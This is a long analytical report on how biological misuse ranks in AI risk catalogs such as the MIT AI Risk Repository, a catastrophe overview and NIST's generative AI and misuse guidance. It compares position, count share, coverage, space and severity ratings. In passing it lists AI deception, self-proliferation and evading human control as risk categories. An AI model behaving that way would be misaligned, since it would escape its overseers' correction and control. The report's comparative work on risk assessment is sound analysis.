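# The Rank of Biological Misuse in Comprehensive AI Harm Catalogs and Catastrophe-Focused Overviews

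## Two kinds of AI risk document and five meanings of rank

Researchers, governments and AI companies have published many lists of the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm. Many of these lists include biological misuse, which means the deliberate use of AI to help make, obtain or release a harmful biological agent such as a virus or a toxin, but its place in them varies widely. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that sorts AI risks into 24 subdomains, and biological weapons are one part of one subdomain. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, discusses bioterrorism before any other specific hazard.

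This contrast alone is weak evidence of what anyone thinks about the severity of an AI-assisted pandemic, because the two documents serve different purposes and "rank" has at least five meanings when people apply it to a list of risks. There may still be a disagreement about how bad such a pandemic would be.

### What each kind of document is for

The MIT repository is a comprehensive catalog, a list meant to cover all kinds of AI harm, whatever their size. Slattery and colleagues built it because writers on AI risk often use one name for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. They collected 74 earlier classifications, nearly all from after 2020, copied out the individual risks and sorted them under common headings.

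Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains "as a checklist" when they review a product's design. They expect regulators to use the entries to clarify vague legal words such as "harm", and auditors to organize their tests around the headings. A checklist guards against omission. A company building a hiring tool has to find discrimination on the list as easily as a company building a biology model has to find weapons, and a ranking by death toll would do little to help the hiring-tool company.

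A catastrophe-focused overview covers only risks that could cause mass death or comparable damage. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote theirs for a wide audience. They use invented stories to show how a small problem could grow into a disaster, and they propose ways to reduce each group of risks. For malicious use, the group that contains bioterrorism, they propose better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. They focus on preventing the worst outcomes, so a product team that used the overview as a checklist would miss most of the everyday harms it has to deal with.

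The two kinds of document also draw on each other. The 2023 overview is one of the 74 sources from which Slattery and colleagues took their entries.

### The entry rule

Every list has an entry rule, the test a risk must pass to be included. This rule shapes the result before anyone ranks the risks, and authors often leave part of it unstated.

For the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. That definition has no minimum size, so it covers both a plagiarized essay and a pandemic. They include only source documents that classify risks across several sectors and places, and they exclude any that deal with only one category of risk. A study of biological misuse alone would therefore add nothing to the database, however many separate dangers it described.

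Hendrycks and colleagues select risks by scale. They cover events "with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people" and existential risks, meaning catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Likelihood plays little part in the selection, and they note that some of their catastrophes are more likely than others and that some could not happen together. Such a list excludes biased loan decisions, even a million a year, unless somebody can show that together they add up to a catastrophe.

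Other entry rules select risks by their source rather than their size. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition omits those topics and keeps biological and chemical risks. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope partly to complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. Dropping several topics tends to enlarge the share of those that remain, so weapons could gain prominence between editions even if no contributor had changed their mind about them.

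### Hazard, harm and the other basic terms

Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, define a hazard as a source of risk whose potential consequences relate to harm, and pathogens are among their examples. Harm is the physical or psychological injury or damage itself. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates the two in the same way for AI: "AI incidents" are actual harms and "AI hazards" are potential dangers. (The OECD is an intergovernmental body that works mainly on economic policy.)

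*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that an analyst has to lay out the chain of steps from a hazard to a harm before putting numbers on it, and warns against treating a model's capabilities as if they were the risk. An AI model that can answer expert questions about viruses is a hazard in this sense, so a high score on a virology test gives information only about the start of the chain. For harm to follow, somebody has to want to carry out an attack, get hold of materials and equipment, and succeed at practical work that the model cannot do for them.

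Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Touzet and colleagues quote nearly the same wording from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. The definition that Slattery and colleagues adopted requires only that harm be possible, so a catalog built on it can be complete without estimating how likely or severe any harm is.

Expected harm puts likelihood and severity into one number. An analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its damage and adds up the results:

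expected harm = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + … + (pₙ × dₙ)

Here p is the probability of an outcome and d is the damage it does. Suppose one hazard kills ten people every year. A second hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise kills nobody. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year from the first and 100 from the second, yet there is about a 99% chance that the second would kill nobody in a century.

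That gap is why some risk analysts distrust the measure on its own. Aven and colleagues caution that expected consequences are informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, "but not otherwise", and that no single metric is the risk itself. One alternative in their glossary is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Such a list distinguishes a steady small loss from a rare enormous one even when their expected harm is equal.

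Two terms are more specific to weapons. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, which many authors treat as a single category. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other available resources. Researchers measure it by comparing the performance of a group given an AI model with that of a group that has, say, only the internet. Uplift matters because a model that repeats what any search engine would find may look alarming but add very little danger.

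Pandemics appear on catastrophe lists because a contagious agent can spread far beyond its first victims. Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on malicious use with the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which a religious cult killed 13 people with a chemical. The chemical could injure only the people it reached, whereas an infected person can infect others. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its detection. Omicron was not an attack, so its history is evidence of how far an agent could spread, but not of how likely anyone is to release one.

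### Five things "rank" can mean

Position is where a risk stands in a document's order. It is the easiest measure to see and probably the easiest to read too much into, since some risk has to come first. Slattery and colleagues' paper numbers the weapons category 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the repository's website, numbers the same category 4.3 and moves fraud ahead of it. The category's descriptions are almost identical, and the site gives no indication that anyone has become less worried about weapons.

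Count share is the percentage of a catalog's entries that fall in a category. It depends heavily on how finely authors divide a subject. A catalog may have ten entries for unfair treatment and one for engineered pandemics simply because unfair treatment comes in more varieties.

Coverage is the percentage of source documents that mention a category at least once. A document with 30 entries on a topic counts the same as one with a single entry, so coverage is a fair guide to how many authors thought of a risk but a poor guide to how much it worried them.

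Space is the share of a document's pages, or of its recommended actions, that a risk receives. It can easily differ from position. Bengio and colleagues begin their section on malicious use with about five pages on AI-generated content and criminal activity, then give about seven to influence and manipulation. Space may reflect concern, but it also grows with the amount of published research and how much explanation a subject needs.

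A severity rating is an explicit judgment of how bad a harm would be, sometimes combined with how likely it is. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite as a model, plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid by impact and likelihood. A severity rating is the only one of the five measures that is directly about severity, but many lists lack one. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood or severity, and say the field still needs work on both.

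The five meanings of rank can give very different results. In an invented example, compilers draw a 40-page catalog of 50 entries from ten earlier documents. They sort the entries into four categories and ask a panel to rate the severity of each category from 1 to 10.

| Category | Position | Count share | Coverage | Space | Severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | 1st | 20 entries (40%) | 9 of 10 documents | 14 pages (35%) | 6 |
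| Privacy leaks | 2nd | 14 entries (28%) | 8 of 10 documents | 8 pages (20%) | 3 |
| Fraud | 3rd | 12 entries (24%) | 6 of 10 documents | 6 pages (15%) | 4 |
| Biological misuse | 4th | 4 entries (8%) | 7 of 10 documents | 12 pages (30%) | 9 |

Biological misuse is last by position and count share, third by coverage, second by space and first by severity rating. A journalist could therefore truthfully report either that the compilers put it at the bottom or that the panel put it at the top.

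### Grouping

All five measures depend on an earlier decision about which harms share a category. *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) points out that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that choosing the boundaries involves value judgments that can change the result. It recommends that people who rank risks consider several ways of categorizing them. Morgan and colleagues doubt that government agencies will have the resources or patience to repeat a whole ranking, though they think other groups might.

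The invented catalog shows what is at stake. Suppose its compilers merge fraud and biological misuse into one category called "malicious use" and leave everything else alone:

- The merged category moves up from fourth position to third, which is still last because only three categories remain.
- It has 16 entries, or 32%, and so overtakes privacy leaks on count share.
- Its coverage reaches ten documents out of ten if the three that omit biological misuse all discuss fraud.
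- It fills 18 pages, more than any other category.
- Its severity rating, averaged over the entries, drops to 5.25, below the 6 for unfair treatment.

Biological misuse was the gravest item in the catalog by the panel's own judgment. After the merger no line of the table shows that.

AI risk documents group biological risks in different ways. Slattery and colleagues put biological weapons together with malware and autonomous weapons, and they assign each risk to the one category that fits it best. Bengio and colleagues pair biological with chemical risks. Hendrycks and colleagues give bioterrorism its own heading but discuss chemical agents under it. Bengio and colleagues' glossary also defines biological weapons to include both toxins, which are poisons and do not spread from person to person, and pathogens, some of which do. An estimate for "biological weapons" can therefore combine attacks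 that harm only the people first exposed with outbreaks that might last for years.

This report reviews the evidence on where biological misuse belongs, starting with the documents themselves, then research on how people judge items in a list, expert surveys, incident records, and finally controlled trials and forecasts.

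## Weapons as one of 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository

The repository combines existing catalogs of AI risks. The place of biological misuse in it depends on which documents Slattery and colleagues included, how they divided those documents into entries, and how they classified each entry. The subdomain that contains biological weapons holds only about 5% of the entries, but 60% of the source documents have at least one entry in it.

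### From 17,288 records to 1,725 entries

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers, including ones for biology and medicine. They looked for work in English that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts what the search had missed. These steps produced 17,288 records.

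Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from each decision and moves the remaining records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row. When they tested the method on four papers they already knew to be relevant, one was several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different machine-learning model, which placed that paper within the first two records. Slattery and colleagues screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread.

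Of the 91 documents read in full, 43 qualified. Experts and users of the repository later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 74. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions of the database between August 2024 and December 2025. The 2026 paper in the journal *Patterns* has the same 74 sources as Version 4, and the Initiative's guide to its website lists no later version.

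Five of the repository's authors copied the risks into a spreadsheet in the sources' own wording. An entry can be a broad category such as "Privacy risks" or a subcategory such as the leaking of sensitive information. The spreadsheet has columns for names, descriptions and page numbers but none for emphasis, so it does not record how prominent bioterrorism is in Hendrycks and colleagues' overview.

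The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. They started with an existing taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They filed a sample of entries under its headings, changed the headings where entries did not fit, and repeated the process. Three rounds of changes produced seven domains and 23 subdomains. The 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, does not appear in any of those rounds, so the team evidently added it later.

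One person classified each entry, discussing it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues were able to classify 1,506 entries, or 87%. The rest lacked the necessary detail or did not fit the definition of a risk. Two of the 74 documents contained nothing they could classify, so the coverage figures are percentages of the other 72.

### Malware, drones and pathogens under one heading

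Subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", covers using AI to develop cyber weapons such as malware, to create or improve other weapons, or to cause mass harm with weapons. Examples of the other weapons are lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human oversight, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and high-yield explosives.

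Of the 19 sentences in the supplement's longer description, two mention biological weapons or agents and five deal with autonomous weapons. The one concrete case of a mass-casualty agent is chemical. In 2022, a small pharmaceutical company used generative AI to design 40,000 chemical agents in less than six hours.

The taxonomy that the team started from strongly influenced this grouping. Weidinger and colleagues had listed 20 risks of language models, four of them malicious uses: disinformation, fraud, surveillance and censorship, and help with writing code for cyberattacks. None of the 20 was about physical weapons. In their first round of changes, Slattery and colleagues added a category that combined weapon development and mass harm with cyberattacks. Autonomous weapons had a separate category under AI system safety for one round before the team removed it.

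The MIT team started from Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy because it was widely cited and unusually comprehensive, and the team acknowledges that any starting framework creates a particular "lens" for the entries. A team that started from an arms-control treaty would probably have had a heading for biological weapons and might have put malware elsewhere. The heading that biological weapons and malware share is thus poor evidence that anyone considers a pandemic and a computer virus comparably severe.

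### Weapons capability in a second subdomain

Some of the material on weapons is in a different domain, AI system safety. Subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers AI systems whose abilities raise their potential to cause mass harm. The abilities it lists include "weapons development and acquisition", deception, persuasion, cyber-offense and self-proliferation (a system's ability to copy itself and keep itself running).

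In the third round of changes, the team found that its one category for AI systems that pursue their own goals mixed what such systems do with what they can do, so it created subdomain 7.2 for the abilities. The definition of 7.2 allows for harm from malicious people as well as from misaligned systems or technical failures, so it overlaps with 4.2.

Where an entry goes seems to depend on the source's wording. Slattery and colleagues also classified every risk by cause, and 76% of the entries in 4.2 present a human decision or action as the cause, while 90% of those in 7.2 present the AI system as the cause. A warning about terrorists using a chatbot to prepare a biological attack would probably go into 4.2. A warning about models becoming able to help design biological weapons could go into 7.2, though both warnings may describe the same attack.

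Subdomain 7.2 holds another 5% of the entries and appears in 26% of the documents. A count from the document-by-document table in the supplement shows how the two categories overlap:

| Documents with at least one entry in | Number | Share of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm) | 43 | 60% |
| 7.2 (dangerous capabilities) | 19 | 26% |
| Both | 13 | 18% |
| Either | 49 | 68% |

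Six documents therefore have entries on dangerous capabilities but none in 4.2. One is *Future risks of frontier AI*, a 2023 report by the United Kingdom's Government Office for Science. Anyone who looks for biological misuse only under 4.2 could miss any discussion of weapons in these documents.

The 68% in the last row is higher than the coverage of any single subdomain, but it is not the share of documents that discuss biological misuse. A document can have an entry in 7.2 that is only about deception, or one in 4.2 that is only about malware. For example, Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy is among the 43, but the only item on its list that fits the 4.2 heading is help with code for cyberattacks.

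### Few entries in many documents

Subdomain 4.2 has the second-highest coverage of the 24, at 60%. Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation has the highest, at 63%, a difference of two documents. Average coverage is about 35%. By count share, however, 4.2 ranks behind six subdomains and ties with three others at 5%.

The two measures diverge because authors split some subjects into far more entries than others. Dividing the approximate number of entries in a subdomain by the number of documents that have any makes the difference visible:

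| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents | Entries per document that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% | about 2 |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% | about 2 |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% | about 4 |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% | about 5 |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% | about 9 |

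The last column is approximate because Slattery and colleagues published rounded percentages. Most authors who mention weapons seem to list only an item or two about them. Authors who cover toxic content tend to divide it into more items, since hate speech, pornography and encouragement of violence are easy to list separately. Toxic content therefore has a larger share of the database than weapons, even though barely half as many documents mention it.

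The weapons subdomain has slightly more than an equal share of the repository's entries. If all 24 subdomains were the same size, each would have about 63 entries, or 4.2% of the total. The weapons subdomain has 5%, a rounded figure that corresponds to between 68 and 82 entries.

Little follows from weapons having slightly more than an equal share, because an equal share depends on how many subdomains there are and where their boundaries lie. If the team had split subdomain 4.2 into cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and CBRN weapons with explosives, the taxonomy would have 26 subdomains and an equal share would be 3.8%. With the same sources, the three new subdomains would average less than 2% each, well below an equal share.

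Coverage is the better guide here. General lists of AI risks include cyberattacks or weapons of some kind more often than almost any other topic, and 60% coverage would be surprisingly high if their compilers considered the topic minor. Coverage is still a weak measure of concern, since a compiler can include an item simply because other lists do, and a paper with more than a thousand citations counts the same as a report that hardly anyone has cited.

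### Missing specialists and uneven sources

Slattery and colleagues added two exclusion rules after registering their protocol. One excludes documents about a single category of risk, which keeps out specialist biosecurity papers. The other excludes documents about the sources of risk or about how to assess risks. They say they added both rules to keep only the most relevant documents.

The rule that excludes specialist papers on weapons also excludes specialist papers on fairness. Slattery and colleagues give content devoted solely to unfair decision-making as their example. The 5% may well understate how much people have written about AI and weapons in absolute terms, but without a count of the excluded papers in each field, nobody can tell whether including them all would raise or lower the share for weapons.

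The rule did not exclude every narrow document. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) is one of the 74 sources, although all of its entries fall in the multi-agent subdomain. That subdomain contains about 3% of the database, or roughly 45 entries, drawn from only five documents, and this paper probably supplied many of them. A single biosecurity paper with an equally detailed breakdown could have added as many entries to the weapons subdomain.

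Two recent additions to the repository are closer to the subject of biological misuse, though neither is only about biology. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added a 2025 paper by Chin on six catastrophic risks, including CBRN threats. It also added a study by Tang and colleagues on the risks of AI systems that carry out scientific research, which classifies those risks partly by scientific field, including biology. The entries from that study are spread across weapons, privacy, environmental harm and lack of robustness. This may be sensible, but anyone interested in biological risks now has to look in at least four places.

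How finely a source divides its subject matters even more than which sources are in the database. The version history makes this easy to see:

| Version | Documents added | Entries added | Entries per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | about 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | about 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | about 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | about 22 |

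The nine documents added in April 2025 contributed twice as many entries as the 13 added before them. They make up an eighth of the sources but roughly a third of the entries. The risks they subdivide most finely will therefore have increased their share of the total.

Reliability is a further problem. Only one person extracted and filed each entry, and Slattery and colleagues say that having a second person repeat the work would have reduced errors. They also have not tested whether independent users would put the same risks under the same headings. A different coder might well have divided the entries differently between categories that overlap as much as 4.2 and 7.2.

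There is no published figure for biological misuse alone, since the tables in the paper and its supplement go no lower than the subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers the full database as a spreadsheet, so a researcher could search the entries for biological agents, but would have to decide how to count entries that mention only "CBRN" or "weapons". Subdomains 4.2 and 7.2 together hold about 10% of the entries, which sets a rough upper limit, and biological misuse must be well below that, given everything else the two contain.

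The repository does not record severity, so even an exact count would not measure it. An expert who reviewed the classification by cause suggested adding severity and probability, arguing that both matter a great deal for policy, but the team left this for future work. The team would have had difficulty taking these ratings from its sources, since only 12 of the 74 documents explicitly define risk, and seven of those definitions clearly combine the likelihood of an event with its consequences. The MIT AI Risk Initiative does not use the repository as a ranking. In its guide for AI assistants, it directs questions about what risks exist to the repository, and questions about which risks matter most to a separate expert study that reuses the 24 subdomains.

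### The same subdomains applied to laws and policies

In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) present a website that uses the repository's categories to organize the initiative's data on risks, incidents and governance. Users can pick a subdomain and see all three types of data side by side, though Michaels and colleagues warn that differences in method limit how directly the datasets can be compared. Because the datasets share these categories, all three group biological weapons with malware.

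The governance data come from AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, researchers used a language model to rate how well more than 1,000 documents from a March 2026 snapshot of the archive cover each subdomain. Unlike the repository, AGORA includes documents that cover only one kind of risk.

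According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five subdomains that the most documents cover are AI system security, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The five with the fewest documents are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. Weapons are in neither group, so they rank between sixth and nineteenth, compared with second in the repository's own sources.

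That could mean that lawmakers pay less attention to weapons than risk researchers do. The initiative suggests other explanations for such patterns, including that some topics have been discussed for longer, some already have legal or technical frameworks, and some fit more directly into established regulatory concepts. Privacy has all these advantages. Laws that predate modern AI and never mention it also cover biological weapons, and these laws would fall outside an archive of AI governance.

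The data have known biases too. Most of the documents are in English and from the United States, the majority of them federal, and many are proposals. The language model also tends to rate a document as covering a risk when the text only contains governance-related language, which may partly explain why governance failure ranks so high. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, which compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. A systematic validation was still under way when the initiative published the map. Because the model rates documents against the same 24 headings, bills about AI-written malware and bills about engineered pathogens can both count toward the weapons subdomain.

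## CBRN in NIST's generative AI profile and in hazard lists used for testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and standards, published two documents on AI risk in July 2024. One catalogs the risks of generative AI, from weapons to copyright, and the other covers only deliberate misuse. Both list the CBRN category, which includes biological weapons, first, but the catalog does so because its risks are in alphabetical order.

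### Twelve risks in alphabetical order

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, is a voluntary guide to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. NIST calls it a "profile" because it applies the agency's general framework for managing AI risk, from January 2023, to one technology. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to develop the profile through NIST.

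A risk qualifies for the profile if it is "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI. Like the MIT repository, the profile sets no minimum size of harm. NIST also requires some existing empirical evidence of the risk, and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced, future systems.

The 12 categories below are in NIST's order. The last column shows how many of the profile's 212 suggested actions carry each category's label.

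| Order | Category | What it covers | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design capabilities for these weapons and other dangerous agents | 31 |
| 2 | Confabulation | False statements that a model presents confidently | 18 |
| 3 | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime | 31 |
| 4 | Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorized use of personal data | 29 |
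| 5 | Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources and its effects on ecosystems | 4 |
| 6 | Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, and outputs that are too much alike | 57 |
| 7 | Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on AI, aversion to it or emotional attachment | 58 |
| 8 | Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | 73 |
| 9 | Information security | Cyberattacks that use AI or target it | 51 |
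| 10 | Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets | 28 |
| 11 | Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | 14 |
| 12 | Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data, models and software from suppliers | 36 |

NIST lists the twelve categories in alphabetical order. It never mentions an ordering rule, but twelve items can be arranged in about 479 million ways, so this is no coincidence. The CBRN category would also have come first if it were named "Biological weapons" or "Chemical weapons", but last if it were named "Weapons".

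NIST does not rank the 12 risks in any other way either. It leaves estimates of likelihood and severity to the profile's users, and says they may wish to allocate resources based on those estimates. One of its suggested actions is to maintain a hierarchy of generative AI risks. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarize patient records could reasonably put confabulation near the top and CBRN near the bottom, while a company training a large model might do the opposite.

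A footnote in the profile arranges the risks differently, in three groups: technical risks, misuse by humans, and risks to society or ecosystems. This arrangement is partly based on the 2024 interim version of the international report that Bengio and colleagues later updated. CBRN is first in the misuse group but would be sixth overall if the categories were numbered in this order, because five technical risks come before it.

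Some readers have nevertheless read the list as a ranking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary for businesses, puts CBRN first "among the most significant risks identified by NIST". NIST did not describe any of the 12 risks as more significant than the others.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

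NIST's description of the CBRN risk is less than a page long and mostly cautious. It covers two kinds of AI separately.

Large language models could help people, particularly those without scientific training, analyze and combine information about biological and chemical threats, much of it already public. NIST reports that recent studies found the models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" in planning a biological attack. NIST says this suggests that the best models at the time of the studies did not substantially raise the likelihood of such an attack.

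According to NIST, anyone producing or using a biological or chemical agent would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure. A good chatbot could therefore help attackers a lot if they mainly lack information, but much less if they mainly lack laboratory skills or equipment. NIST does not say which barrier is the most important.

Biological design tools are specialized systems, trained on scientific data, that researchers use to design things like proteins. NIST says that they may add to design capabilities in ways that text-based models cannot, and that it will be important to assess whether they could help someone design a new harmful agent. The profile cites experimental evidence of a small effect for chatbots but no measurements for design tools, where the danger was plausible but still untested.

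The CBRN description fits awkwardly with NIST's rule against speculative risks. It begins with "In the future", and NIST acknowledges that some of the capabilities described are beyond existing tools. A strict reading of the rule might have excluded design tools from the profile, and perhaps the whole category.

NIST may have kept CBRN because the possible damage was great. It may also have had little choice, since the executive order behind the profile names CBRN weapons in its definition of the most worrying kind of AI model. Either way, including CBRN despite thin evidence is a better sign of official concern than CBRN's place at the top of an alphabetical list.

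### CBRN in 31 of 212 suggested actions

Most of the profile consists of suggested actions, each labeled with the risks it addresses. The CBRN label appears on 31 of the 212 actions (15%), which ties it for sixth place with dangerous, violent or hateful content. Information integrity appears on 73 (34%) and environmental impacts on four.

Every action labeled CBRN also has at least one other label. Most of these actions are general precautions that would help with weapons among other risks, such as publishing an acceptable use policy or protecting whistleblowers. Only eight of the 31 actions mention CBRN or weapons in their wording, and none specifically mentions biology, so by this measure biological misuse receives very little space of its own.

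Information integrity leads mainly because of what NIST's public working group concentrated on, and severity has little to do with it. The group's four subjects were governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance, which means tracing where a piece of content came from and how it has changed. NIST says that the suggested actions primarily address these four. Provenance is chiefly a defense against fakes and misinformation, so a group that focuses on it will produce many actions about information integrity. A group concentrating on access to laboratories and dangerous materials would presumably have suggested a different mix of actions.

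What the actions ask for may be more informative than how many there are. The CBRN label appears on several of the most drastic:

- planning how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk;
- setting minimum standards that a system must meet before release;
- bringing in national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks;
- preparing, before developing a highly capable model, to test it periodically for misuse involving CBRN or cyberattacks.

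None of these measures applies only to weapons. The plan to halt a system, for example, is also labeled with information security and information integrity. But people mostly reserve such measures for large harms, so their use here hints at a severity that a simple count would miss.

### Objections from biosecurity specialists

NIST's April 2024 draft of the profile gave the category a narrower name, "CBRN Information". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, dated June 2, argues that this category was both too broad and too narrow. The center is a university research group that specializes in pandemics and biological weapons.

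The center considered the draft's wording too broad because it could cover publicly available general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature. The phrase "dangerous biological materials" could also cover both a laboratory chemical that gives one person a severe allergic reaction and a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A company that followed the draft literally might spend its effort removing harmless textbook material.

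The category was too narrow because AI might provide more than information. A model might tutor a beginner through practical laboratory work, help design something new, or direct automated equipment. The center therefore asked NIST to rename the category "CBRN Capabilities" and define it by harm to whole societies.

The center also wanted NIST to consider separating the four types of weapon. It argued that each calls for different precautions, and that biological design tools were advancing quickly while comparable tools for radiological and nuclear weapons were not. The center is hardly neutral, since it specializes in biology and says it does not comment on the other three threats, but its argument about precautions does not depend on biology being the worst of the four.

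The center asked for priorities even within biology, writing that organizations have limited resources for assessing risk and should start with the levels of risk that would be unacceptable. It named two dangers as extraordinarily important to manage: AI that makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and AI that helps create new pathogens able to start pandemics in people, animals or plants. NIST's own text contains no such explicit judgment of severity.

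NIST and the center also interpret some of the same evidence differently. One of the studies NIST links to is OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological threat. The center points out that experts with access to GPT-4 had higher accuracy scores on all five measures, though the differences were not statistically significant. NIST treats such results as a sign of little present danger, while the center treats them as a reason to expect that later models might help more. The center also notes that the studies were small and did not test models trained on specialist data or used together with design tools.

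The center's other main complaint was that the CBRN actions it found in the draft dealt only with keeping dangerous information out of training data. It also wanted precautions during training, at release and afterward, because developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) cannot reliably prevent others from removing its safeguards or giving it new abilities.

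The final profile partly matched these requests. NIST renamed the category "CBRN Information or Capabilities", added design capabilities to its definition and dropped the phrase about dangerous biological materials. The profile kept three actions about CBRN content in training data, alongside others on testing models and monitoring them after release. It did not separate the four types of weapon or adopt the center's two priorities. Other commenters may have asked for the same changes, so the center's influence is uncertain.

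### A second NIST document with a narrower entry rule

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), numbered AI 800-1, in the same month that the final profile came out. NIST had set up the institute to continue work begun under Executive Order 14110. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

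The draft deals with deliberate misuse of these models that harms public safety. The institute explicitly leaves out bias, discrimination and hallucination (NIST's "confabulation") and refers readers to the generative AI profile for guidance on them. It names four kinds of misuse:

1. helping to develop CBRN weapons;
2. enabling cyberattacks;
3. aiding deception and obfuscation;
4. generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

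CBRN is therefore one of four named dangers here, compared with one of 12 in the profile. Its share is larger only because the institute considers fewer kinds of harm here.

The list, which is not alphabetical, closely follows the executive order's definition. That definition gives three examples of dangerous tasks: making CBRN weapons easier for non-experts to develop or obtain, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The institute kept this sequence and added abusive images at the end. CBRN therefore seems to come first in AI 800-1 because the White House put it first, and the executive order's definition does not explain the sequence either.

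The narrower rule also changes what counts as biological risk. To meet the order's definition, a model must work in a wide range of contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters. Many specialized biological design tools would not meet it, and the institute notes that AI 800-1 does not cover every threat to public safety from other types of AI. AI 800-1 therefore gives biological weapons more prominence but probably leaves out some of the tools that the generative AI profile discusses.

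The institute does not rate the four kinds of misuse, but it asks developers to do much of the work of rating them, in steps that amount to a rough estimate of expected harm. A developer first describes each threat by the model's relevant capability, the people who might use it and what they might do. It then estimates the effect on public safety if they succeed, how much uplift the model gives them, and how often they might try. Finally, it sets a limit on the risk it will accept. The institute suggests a larger margin of safety for risks that are more severe or less certain.

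The institute acknowledges that this would be difficult for biology. Like Touzet and colleagues, it warns that a high test score may not translate into real harm. Existing controls on materials may affect the risk more than the model does. Developers may lack the right experts, and information about chemical and biological weapons is often secret. As a result, two honest developers could easily reach very different ratings.

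The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) added an appendix on cyber misuse and another on chemical and biological misuse. The second appendix gave biological misuse more space and a narrower grouping, with chemical misuse alone. In its comments on the draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) praised the "extensive addition" on biology and recommended that developers also study whether their precautions work.

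### The end of the executive order and the revision of NIST's framework

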